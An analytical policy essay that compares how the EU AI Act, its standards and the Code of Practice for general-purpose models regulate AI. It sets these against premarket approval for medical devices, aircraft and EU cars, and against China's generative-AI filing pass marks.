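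The Commission had also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard and the Act treat risk differently. ISO's management standards address risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore manage its business risks well and still sell a recruitment tool that discriminates.

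In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on late standards whenever the enquiry result was positive. They would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The two organisations called this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves months, but a known fault can remain in the first edition, which companies will build their products to.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard written for the Act and came out in July 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission has adopted a decision citing it, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the decision as taking effect on 14 October 2026. A Luxembourg government fact sheet from Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but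 some of the 18, such as a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, give no presumption of conformity.

The standards closest to the essential requirements are further behind. CEN and CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry only in May 2026. Their cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went to enquiry the same month, and its catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the expected publication date. Their logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, went to enquiry more than fifteen months after its due date, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 for publication.

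Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment tools, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

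### Why the law waited

The duties could legally have started on time, because harmonised standards are optional and the essential requirements bind with or without them. The Omnibus argues that without standards or guidance, compliance would have become much more expensive and national authorities might have interpreted the rules differently. Our recruitment company would have had to guess what "acceptable" meant and defend that guess in up to 27 countries.

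The argument for waiting to enforce a requirement until its standard exists is reasonable, but waiting lets the committee that writes the standard set the date on which the requirement takes effect. No legislator voted to give standards bodies that power. Some of the companies on the committee will have to comply with the requirement and may gain from a delay, which makes this a bad arrangement even if they haven't stalled deliberately.

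As an alternative, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. Writing specifications would have required technical staff and time, and the Commission valued the consensus that standards bodies produce. But without specifications in preparation, the Commission can't use this alternative to put pressure on a late committee.

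Some conditions of sale don't depend on a standard. The same Omnibus introduced a ban, from 2 December 2026, on selling AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which makes the safeguards a condition of sale. The possible measures listed in the law include refusal training and content filters. Developers got little more than four months to comply. Legislators could move this fast partly because an inspector can test for the problem by asking the system for such an image, whereas checking a recruitment tool for fairness takes more than a single request.

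The new dates for high-risk systems may also be tight. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the final text has fixed dates. The citation of EN 18286 takes effect about three months after the standard was adopted. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and its citation takes as long, companies will have a cited standard from the start of September, three months before the duties begin. Another delay to the standard would recreate the problem of 2026.

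Systems first sold before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The recruitment company could therefore keep selling the same version without complying if it sold its first copy on 1 December, but would have to comply at once if it started a day later. Each postponement of that date lets more products qualify for the exemption, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

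### Who decides what is acceptable

The delay gave critics more time to object to the method itself. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public can't see who is involved. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025), which was still open in mid-2026.

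This matters more for AI than for toys, as the recruitment tool shows. A standard on bias could require that a woman's chance of reaching the shortlist be at least 95% of a man's, or 80%, or it could merely require the company to measure and explain the gap. Choosing among these options means deciding how much unequal treatment job applicants must accept. Experts on a standards committee may know best how to measure the gap, but they have no special authority to decide how large it may be.

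These experts are also difficult to identify. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each of them, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Drafts are confidential too. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to widen participation, but even the newsletter can only refer readers who want details to their national standards body.

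The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also disputed that industry dominates. A survey of JTC 21's working groups found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission admits that it has no official statistics, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. The complaint's claim that industry dominates is equally hard to verify while experts' affiliations are not disclosed.

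The Commission's point about who writes the standards is stronger. An association of small businesses leads the group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds these organisations, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this money has to cover standards work in every field. A large technology company can send several full-time specialists to a single committee.

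The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it takes this power seriously. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. The EU's Court of Justice has held that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development. But the Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard matches the law. When the law's only criterion is "acceptable", both the 95% rule and the 80% rule might match it.

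The Commission's reply therefore works better for standards that break the law than for those that fill a gap in it. It would be clearer if legislators set the limits that affect people's rights and standards bodies worked out how to measure them. Legislators tend to avoid setting these limits because they are controversial, but the controversy is perhaps the best reason for legislators to set them.

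### General-purpose models: duties without prior approval

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill mentioned earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

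Article 55 then imposes four duties on the developer:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Document serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. No harmonised standard existed for the duties, so the EU relied on a Code of Practice, which independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted with input from companies, academics and civil society. The experts took less than a year, while JTC 21 needed about three years from the first request to its first standard for the Act. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and has to show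 by other means that it complies with the duties.

The Code's chapter on safety and security calls for a safety framework from each developer. The developer must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable levels, says which are unacceptable, and adds a safety margin because tests are imprecise. It then decides whether each model's risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

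The Code requires a safety margin but leaves the developer to justify its size, so two developers could both follow the Code and reach different decisions from the same test score. Suppose both test for help with biological weapons by measuring the share of steps in a dangerous procedure that a beginner can complete with the model's assistance, and both regard 50% as unacceptable. One uses a margin of 10 points and stops at 40%, while the other uses 5 points and stops at 45%. If both models score 42%, the first developer must strengthen its safeguards and the second may release its model.

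The developer explains its decision to go ahead in a model report. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and gives the reasons for the decision and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. The developer must normally send it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases the full version may follow up to 15 working days later, if the developer sends an interim report first. The report doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and the developer can put the model on the market without waiting for a reply.

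Following the Code does not guarantee compliance. The European Union's Omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although developers may use an adequate code to show that they meet their obligations. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU, which could have extended the Code to developers that had refused to sign it.

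Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers, including for refusing access for an evaluation, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

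These powers had been in force for only two months in early October 2026, and how the Commission will use them is still largely unknown. Much depends on the AI Office's staff. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the office but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure and specifies no amount.

| Part | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
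| Trigger | The provider puts it on the EU market | The developer puts it on the EU market |
| Requirement | Articles 8 to 15 | Article 55 |
| Evidence | Technical documentation, with harmonised standards where they exist | Evaluations and, under the Code, a model report |
| Decider before release | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The developer |
| Consequence of refusal | No CE mark and no lawful sale | No outside refusal before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |
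| Consequence of silence | If a notified body must assess it, the product waits | The model ships |

On the scale set out earlier, the regime for general-purpose models amounts to notifying an authority that has strong powers to act afterwards. This can contrast oddly with other parts of the same Act. Suppose an AI company uses its own general-purpose model to build a product that reads people's emotions from their faces. The product counts as biometric, so if harmonised standards are missing, the company can't sell it until a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf has assessed it. Yet the company can release the underlying model, which may be able to do far more damage, without anyone else's consent.

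## Approval before sale in medicine, aviation and road vehicles

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft, and Europe's regulators of cars, use the strongest kind of approval condition, under which nobody may sell a product until an authority has approved it. Some of them have done so for decades, which makes it possible to study the benefits and drawbacks of delaying sales.

### Two routes for a medical device

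The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as implanted pacemakers, and these generally need premarket approval. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the manufacturer must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. This evidence includes results from patients and laboratory studies of properties such as toxicity and wear.

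Few devices take this route. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), 98% of reviewed devices took an easier one, 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on sale.

A 510(k) is formally a notification, but the FDA has told manufacturers that they may not sell a device until the agency issues an order declaring it equivalent. According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time the manufacturer spends answering questions. If the agency misses that goal, the manufacturer must still wait for the order.

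Small losses in safety can add up when each new device is compared only with its predicate, an earlier device already on the market. If every new model of a hospital alarm missed 5% more emergencies than its predicate, and the FDA considered each difference too small to matter, after ten generations the alarm would miss 63% more emergencies than the original. A National Academies history recounts that the first real submissions were simple to review, but devices soon differed markedly from their predicates, and the FDA lacked the resources to write the performance standards people had expected of it. An AI law that cleared any model similar to the last approved one would have the same weakness, and AI models can change much more from one version to the next than hospital alarms do.

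The FDA defends the 510(k) route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. It has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, most of them since 2012, and fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices face a serious or moderately serious recall in any year. But if each year's recalls fell on different devices, almost a fifth could face such a recall within ten years.

### Cybersecurity papers as an entry ticket

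In December 2022 Congress made cybersecurity part of these reviews. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features an attacker might exploit. The FDA interprets this broadly in its non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), under which even a USB port that only a service technician uses counts as a connection.

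The statute, U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires the manufacturer to do the following:

- Submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale.
- Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches, urgently if a flaw is critical.
- List every software component in the device, including open-source and off-the-shelf ones.

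A submission can fail at two stages, and the first is a check for completeness. The law took effect in March 2023, and the FDA announced in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) that from October of that year it might refuse to accept submissions without the required material. The FDA now does much of this checking through the electronic form. If the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or relevant attachments, the FDA puts the submission on hold, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An incompetent security plan could still pass the refuse-to-accept check. An official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that this check does not cover the quality of the documents.

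The second check concerns the substance. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. Reviewers may ask for more data. If the answer is inadequate, they would probably find that the alarm is not equivalent to its predicate, because an attack could stop nurses from learning that a patient is in trouble. The predicate can stay on sale even if it is just as vulnerable, because section 524B applies to existing devices only when a change requires a new submission.

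### One failure in a billion flight hours

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its design, and separate approval to build copies. The safety analysis behind the certificate starts by rating each possible failure according to its effect:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: more work for the crew, some discomfort or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
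| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours, involved a failure of the aircraft's systems. Regulators took that rate as the limit for all systems together. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

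Engineers usually achieve a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by duplicating equipment. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 flight hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But three computers running the same program share its bugs, so they can all fail at once. Nobody could measure the true failure rate by flying the aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

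Aviation regulators accept compliance with a standard called DO-178C instead of asking for a failure probability for software. The standard assigns each program a level according to the worst effect a fault could have. The top level has 71 objectives, and the lowest level with any requirements has 26. At the top level, developers must trace code back to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This gives good grounds for believing that the program does what its requirements specify, but the requirements can still be wrong, as they were on the Boeing 737 MAX.

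### The 737 MAX

Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a change to a design from the 1960s, so it received less scrutiny than a new type would have. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to make the nose rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing's analysis rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it would not have been allowed to let a single faulty sensor cause it. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds, raising the limit on each movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and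 key FAA staff did not learn of the change.

In 2020, an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

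Delegation was already established practice, and an authority that lacks enough engineers can hardly avoid it. The FAA's mistake was to let Boeing judge how bad a failure would be, on which the rest of the analysis depended, without making sure that Boeing reported changes that affected that judgement. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. An AI regulator that relies on private auditors, or on developers' own staff, would need similar rules. It could let them run the tests, but it should decide which results count as dangerous.

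### Machine learning in aircraft

Tracing code to requirements doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data and nobody wrote a requirement for each of its millions of numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing another kind of evidence. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for proof that the system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, which would cover conditions such as the weather and runways the system is meant for. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label the training data.

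EASA, which has long experience of certifying software, has begun with narrow AI systems under human supervision. Its first proposal, put out for consultation in November 2025, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It defers generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), the technologies on which frontier models are built. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the proposal also leaves room for "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

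### Cars that Europe stopped buying new

European carmakers need type approval, which means an authority must approve a design before the company sells cars built to it. UN Regulation 155 adds two security conditions. First, the company must obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is its set of procedures for handling security risks from design until the cars are no longer in use. The certificate is valid for up to three years. Second, the authority examines the risk assessment, protections and tests for each type of vehicle. The company must also report attacks and its response to them at least once a year.

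The regulation applied to new types from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. It made no lasting exception for old designs, so carmakers had to upgrade them or stop selling them.

The number of car models discontinued because of the EU's cybersecurity rules is uncertain. S&P Global Mobility, an automotive data company, confirmed five of the nine that the press had named. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, adds two Volkswagen models, and Volkswagen's own statements support this. Porsche's reasons for dropping models appear in CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023) and BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024).

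| Model | Evidence that the regulation ended its sale |
|---|---|
| Porsche Macan (petrol) | Porsche blamed the cost of compliance; S&P Global Mobility calls it the only model officially retired for this reason |
| Porsche 718 Boxster and Cayman | Porsche blamed cost and time, according to BusinessLIVE; confirmed by S&P Global Mobility |
| Audi R8 and TT | Confirmed by S&P Global Mobility from its production forecasters |
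| Volkswagen Up | Volkswagen's brand chief blamed cost, according to Kaufmann |
| Volkswagen Transporter T6.1 | A spokeswoman told Kaufmann that the van had too little time left to justify the investment |

Kaufmann also mentions older Renault and Smart models without naming them. Most of these vehicles were already near the end of their production runs. Volkswagen had successors to the van on sale, and Porsche was planning electric replacements, so the regulation probably hastened the retirements more than it caused them. The regulation did not apply in Britain. Porsche continued to sell the same Macan and 718 there, as Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024) reported.

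The United States does not require government approval before a car goes on sale. Sexton lists cars among the products that America vets before they reach the public, but American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The regulator tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. Cars are therefore a poor precedent for approving AI models in the United States, though a reasonable one in Europe.

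| Part | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance | Aircraft type certificate | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale of a high-risk device | Sale of a device similar to an existing one | A new or changed design | A new type, and since July 2024 every new car |
| Requirement | Safe and effective for its intended use | Equivalent to a predicate, and secure if it can connect | Airworthiness rules | A certified management system and a secure vehicle |
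| Evidence | Laboratory and patient studies | Comparison, test data and security documents | Analysis, tests and flights | Audit, risk assessment and tests |
| Decider | FDA | FDA | FAA, partly through company staff | National approval authority |
| Refusal | No lawful sale | No lawful sale by this route | No certificate for the design | No type approval |
| Silence | The device waits | The device waits | The aircraft waits | The car waits |

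### Two ways to be wrong

An approval system can let a dangerous product through, or it can keep a good one from people who need it. In medicine, patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can take legal action, but when people die of an illness that an unapproved drug would have treated, usually nobody can tell who they were. Officials therefore have good reason to fear approving a dangerous drug more than withholding a good one.

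American drug law took its modern form after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. A 1938 law let a new drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, kept it off the US market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962 Congress ended this automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe.

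Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He estimated that consumers lost more by missing out on new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Other economists disputed Peltzman's method. New drugs had already become rarer before 1962, and they became rarer in other countries too, so the law can't account for the whole fall. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulators did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Research productivity fell in both countries, but considerably more in the United States. This supports Peltzman's finding that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but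 suggests a smaller effect than he estimated.

The benefit may also have been larger than Peltzman thought. The FDA had experts review drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so many patients had been paying for medicines that didn't work. The figure isn't directly comparable with Peltzman's, because it includes many versions of old drugs, while he counted new substances.

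Later research examined the faster drug reviews that followed a change in 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons lost at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed this finding, which shows only an association. Together, the studies suggest that paying for more reviewers is a better way to shorten delays than pressing existing ones to hurry.

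### How long a delay is worth it

The same trade-off can be written as a rule. Review pays if

p × d × L > B × t

where p is the chance that the product is dangerous, d the chance that review catches the danger, L the loss if a dangerous product gets out, B the benefit the product brings each month, and t the months of delay.

Suppose a hypothetical AI model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the danger would cause a $50 billion loss. If review would catch the danger half the time, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. If the model brings $0.2 billion of benefit a month, review is worthwhile as long as it delays release by less than 2.5 months.

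| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months |
| Review catches 10% of dangers instead of 50% | 0.5 months |
| The model brings $1 billion a month instead of $0.2 billion | 0.5 months |
| The loss is $1 trillion instead of $50 billion | 50 months |

Two of the inputs, the benefit and the chance of catching a danger, are easy to overstate. The benefit should include only the new model's improvement over existing ones, which may be modest. The chance of catching a danger should exclude dangers the developer would have found and fixed on its own.

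The rule also leaves out the cost of refusing safe products by mistake. If review wrongly refuses 1% of safe models and each refusal costs $10 billion, the average cost is 0.98 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or about $0.1 billion, and the break-even delay falls to two months.

For drugs, officials can estimate most of these quantities from past approvals. For frontier models, nobody has a good estimate of p or L, and people often disagree about review because they assume different values for them. A legislature has more influence over d and t, both of which improve with better tests and more examiners.

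### What approval relies on

The FDA and the FAA can make approval work partly because the products they regulate have a stated use, a stable design, known ways of failing, and measurable outcomes. Frontier models have these features only in part.

A drug company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease, and the trial tests that use. A frontier model has no such use, since the same model might correct an essay or look for flaws in a bank's software. American doctors may, however, prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) found that about a fifth of prescriptions were of this kind. Approval can therefore work when a product is sometimes used for other purposes, but probably not when it has no stated use.

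AI models match these products more closely in stability. A model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, so an examiner can test the same weights that the public will use. However, the product around the weights changes. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that the performance of medical AI agents can drift as their data, tools and underlying models change, and calls for continual monitoring and predefined update procedures. The FDA already lets makers of some devices agree on changes with it in advance.

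Aviation regulators learned how aircraft fail from a century of crashes. AI examiners know roughly what to look for when they assess cyberattack and biological weapons risks. They know much less about how a developer might lose control of a model, and a list of failures drawn up before the first serious accident is likely to have gaps.

Outcomes are the hardest to measure. A clinical trial can count how many patients recover and how many die, but examiners cannot count AI catastrophes that have not happened, so they measure a system's capabilities and safeguards and infer the risk from those. This inference is fairly direct for cyberattacks, but for loss of control it depends on theory that experts dispute.

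An approval system for AI would therefore have a sounder basis if it covered named hazards, each with its own test, than if an authority had to certify that a model was "safe". However, a model could pass the test for biological weapons and still cause a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

### An FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the White House later seemed to retreat from this.

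Supporters argue that some harms are too large to repair afterwards, and that approval makes developers produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to gather. The history of medicine supports the second argument, since drug companies ran far more controlled trials once they needed the results to sell their drugs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as working models, and argues that general approval regulation of AI would be constitutional in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider such regulation seriously, but recommends several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models, which suggests that the institutions may not be ready.

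Castro, who opposes the idea, considers AI models closer to software or speech than to drugs. He expects approval to become political, since a government in dispute with a company could hold up its products. He also argues that American rules would not stop foreign developers from publishing models that anyone can download. He would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

His point about foreign models does affect the calculation. If there were an even chance that an equally dangerous model would appear elsewhere and cause the same loss anyway, review in the original example would save half as much, and the break-even delay would fall to 1.25 months. That weakens the case for review but doesn't defeat it. His point matters most when foreign developers are close behind, and much less when the model under review is a year ahead of anything they can build.

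His comparison with aircraft is weaker. He notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, but most of that time runs alside design and testing, so the finished aircraft does not wait five years for approval. A regulator could likewise start examining an AI model before it was finished. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before large training runs, with risk assessments and perhaps preapproval added as the dangers grow.

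Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, is more doubtful than many who cite the agency as a model for AI regulation. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties build on and deploy a model after its developer has finished. They leave open the possibility that better testing could remove some of these obstacles.

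Drug regulators also widen access in stages, a practice that AI regulators could adopt fairly easily. A new drug goes to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands. Sexton proposes something similar for AI, with defenders of critical infrastructure getting a model first. If early users received half of the model's benefit during the review, the delay would do half as much harm, and the break-even in the example would rise from 2.5 months to five. The early users would have to be trustworthy and well protected, because anyone who stole the model from them could use it before the review ended.

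## China's pass marks for launching a generative AI service

Drug and aircraft regulators make a judgement based on a large body of evidence. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also uses published pass marks. To open a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must show, among other things, that at least 90% of the model's answers to a set of risky questions are acceptable.

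### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies set the basic rules in the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that only does research or uses a model internally is exempt, however capable the model is.

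An April 2023 draft of the measures would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before opening its service to the public. Article 17 of the final version requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The measures don't define this phrase, but regulators read it broadly, so the maker of any general chatbot should expect to file.

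A company with its own model files through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It submits a safety assessment report, normally with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the model with its own questions and passes the case to the national CAC, which decides whether to issue a filing number. An app that calls a model another company has filed needs only a local registration. Apps must display the model's name and number, according to the CAC's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

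### A filing that works like a licence

Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which puts something on record, from a licence, which grants permission. The final Article 17 also dropped the word "before" from the draft. It applies the older rules on algorithms to these services, and those rules let a provider file up to ten working days after launch. On paper, a company might therefore launch first and file later.

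In practice, companies wait for a filing number before launching. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, citing Reuters, reports that generative AI services can reach the mass market in China only after the regulator approves them. The filing resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices in this respect.

Launching without a filing can bring a warning, an order to correct the problem or, in serious cases, suspension of the service. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, and local penalties have mostly concerned content or missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Regulators in Shanghai also had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and advertisements for them, so an unfiled service can lose customers before its maker is fined.

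| Part | National filing |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, if it could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Requirement | Safe training data, acceptable answers, correct refusals and various user protections |
| Evidence | The provider's assessment report, plus the regulator's own tests |
| Decider | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
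| Consequence of refusal | No filing number, and penalties or removal if the service launches anyway |
| Consequence of silence | The service waits, and the measures set no deadline for an answer |

### The scores a model needs

The scores first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. Like a European harmonised standard, it is formally voluntary, but providers cannot easily ignore it because its stated purposes include supporting the filing process.

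Both documents list the same 31 risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
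| Failures in sensitive services such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It should update all three banks at least once a month.

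Training data must also pass checks. A company may not use a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of the material from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company then samples the data it has kept.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
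| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

People check the model's answers to the risky questions in one test and software checks them in another, and the model must reach 90% in both. In TC260-003, from 2024, all the pass marks are requirements. GB/T 45654, from 2025, uses the same figures but keeps only the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources in its main text, moving the other marks to an annex "for reference". This change may matter little if officials keep using the annex as their checklist.

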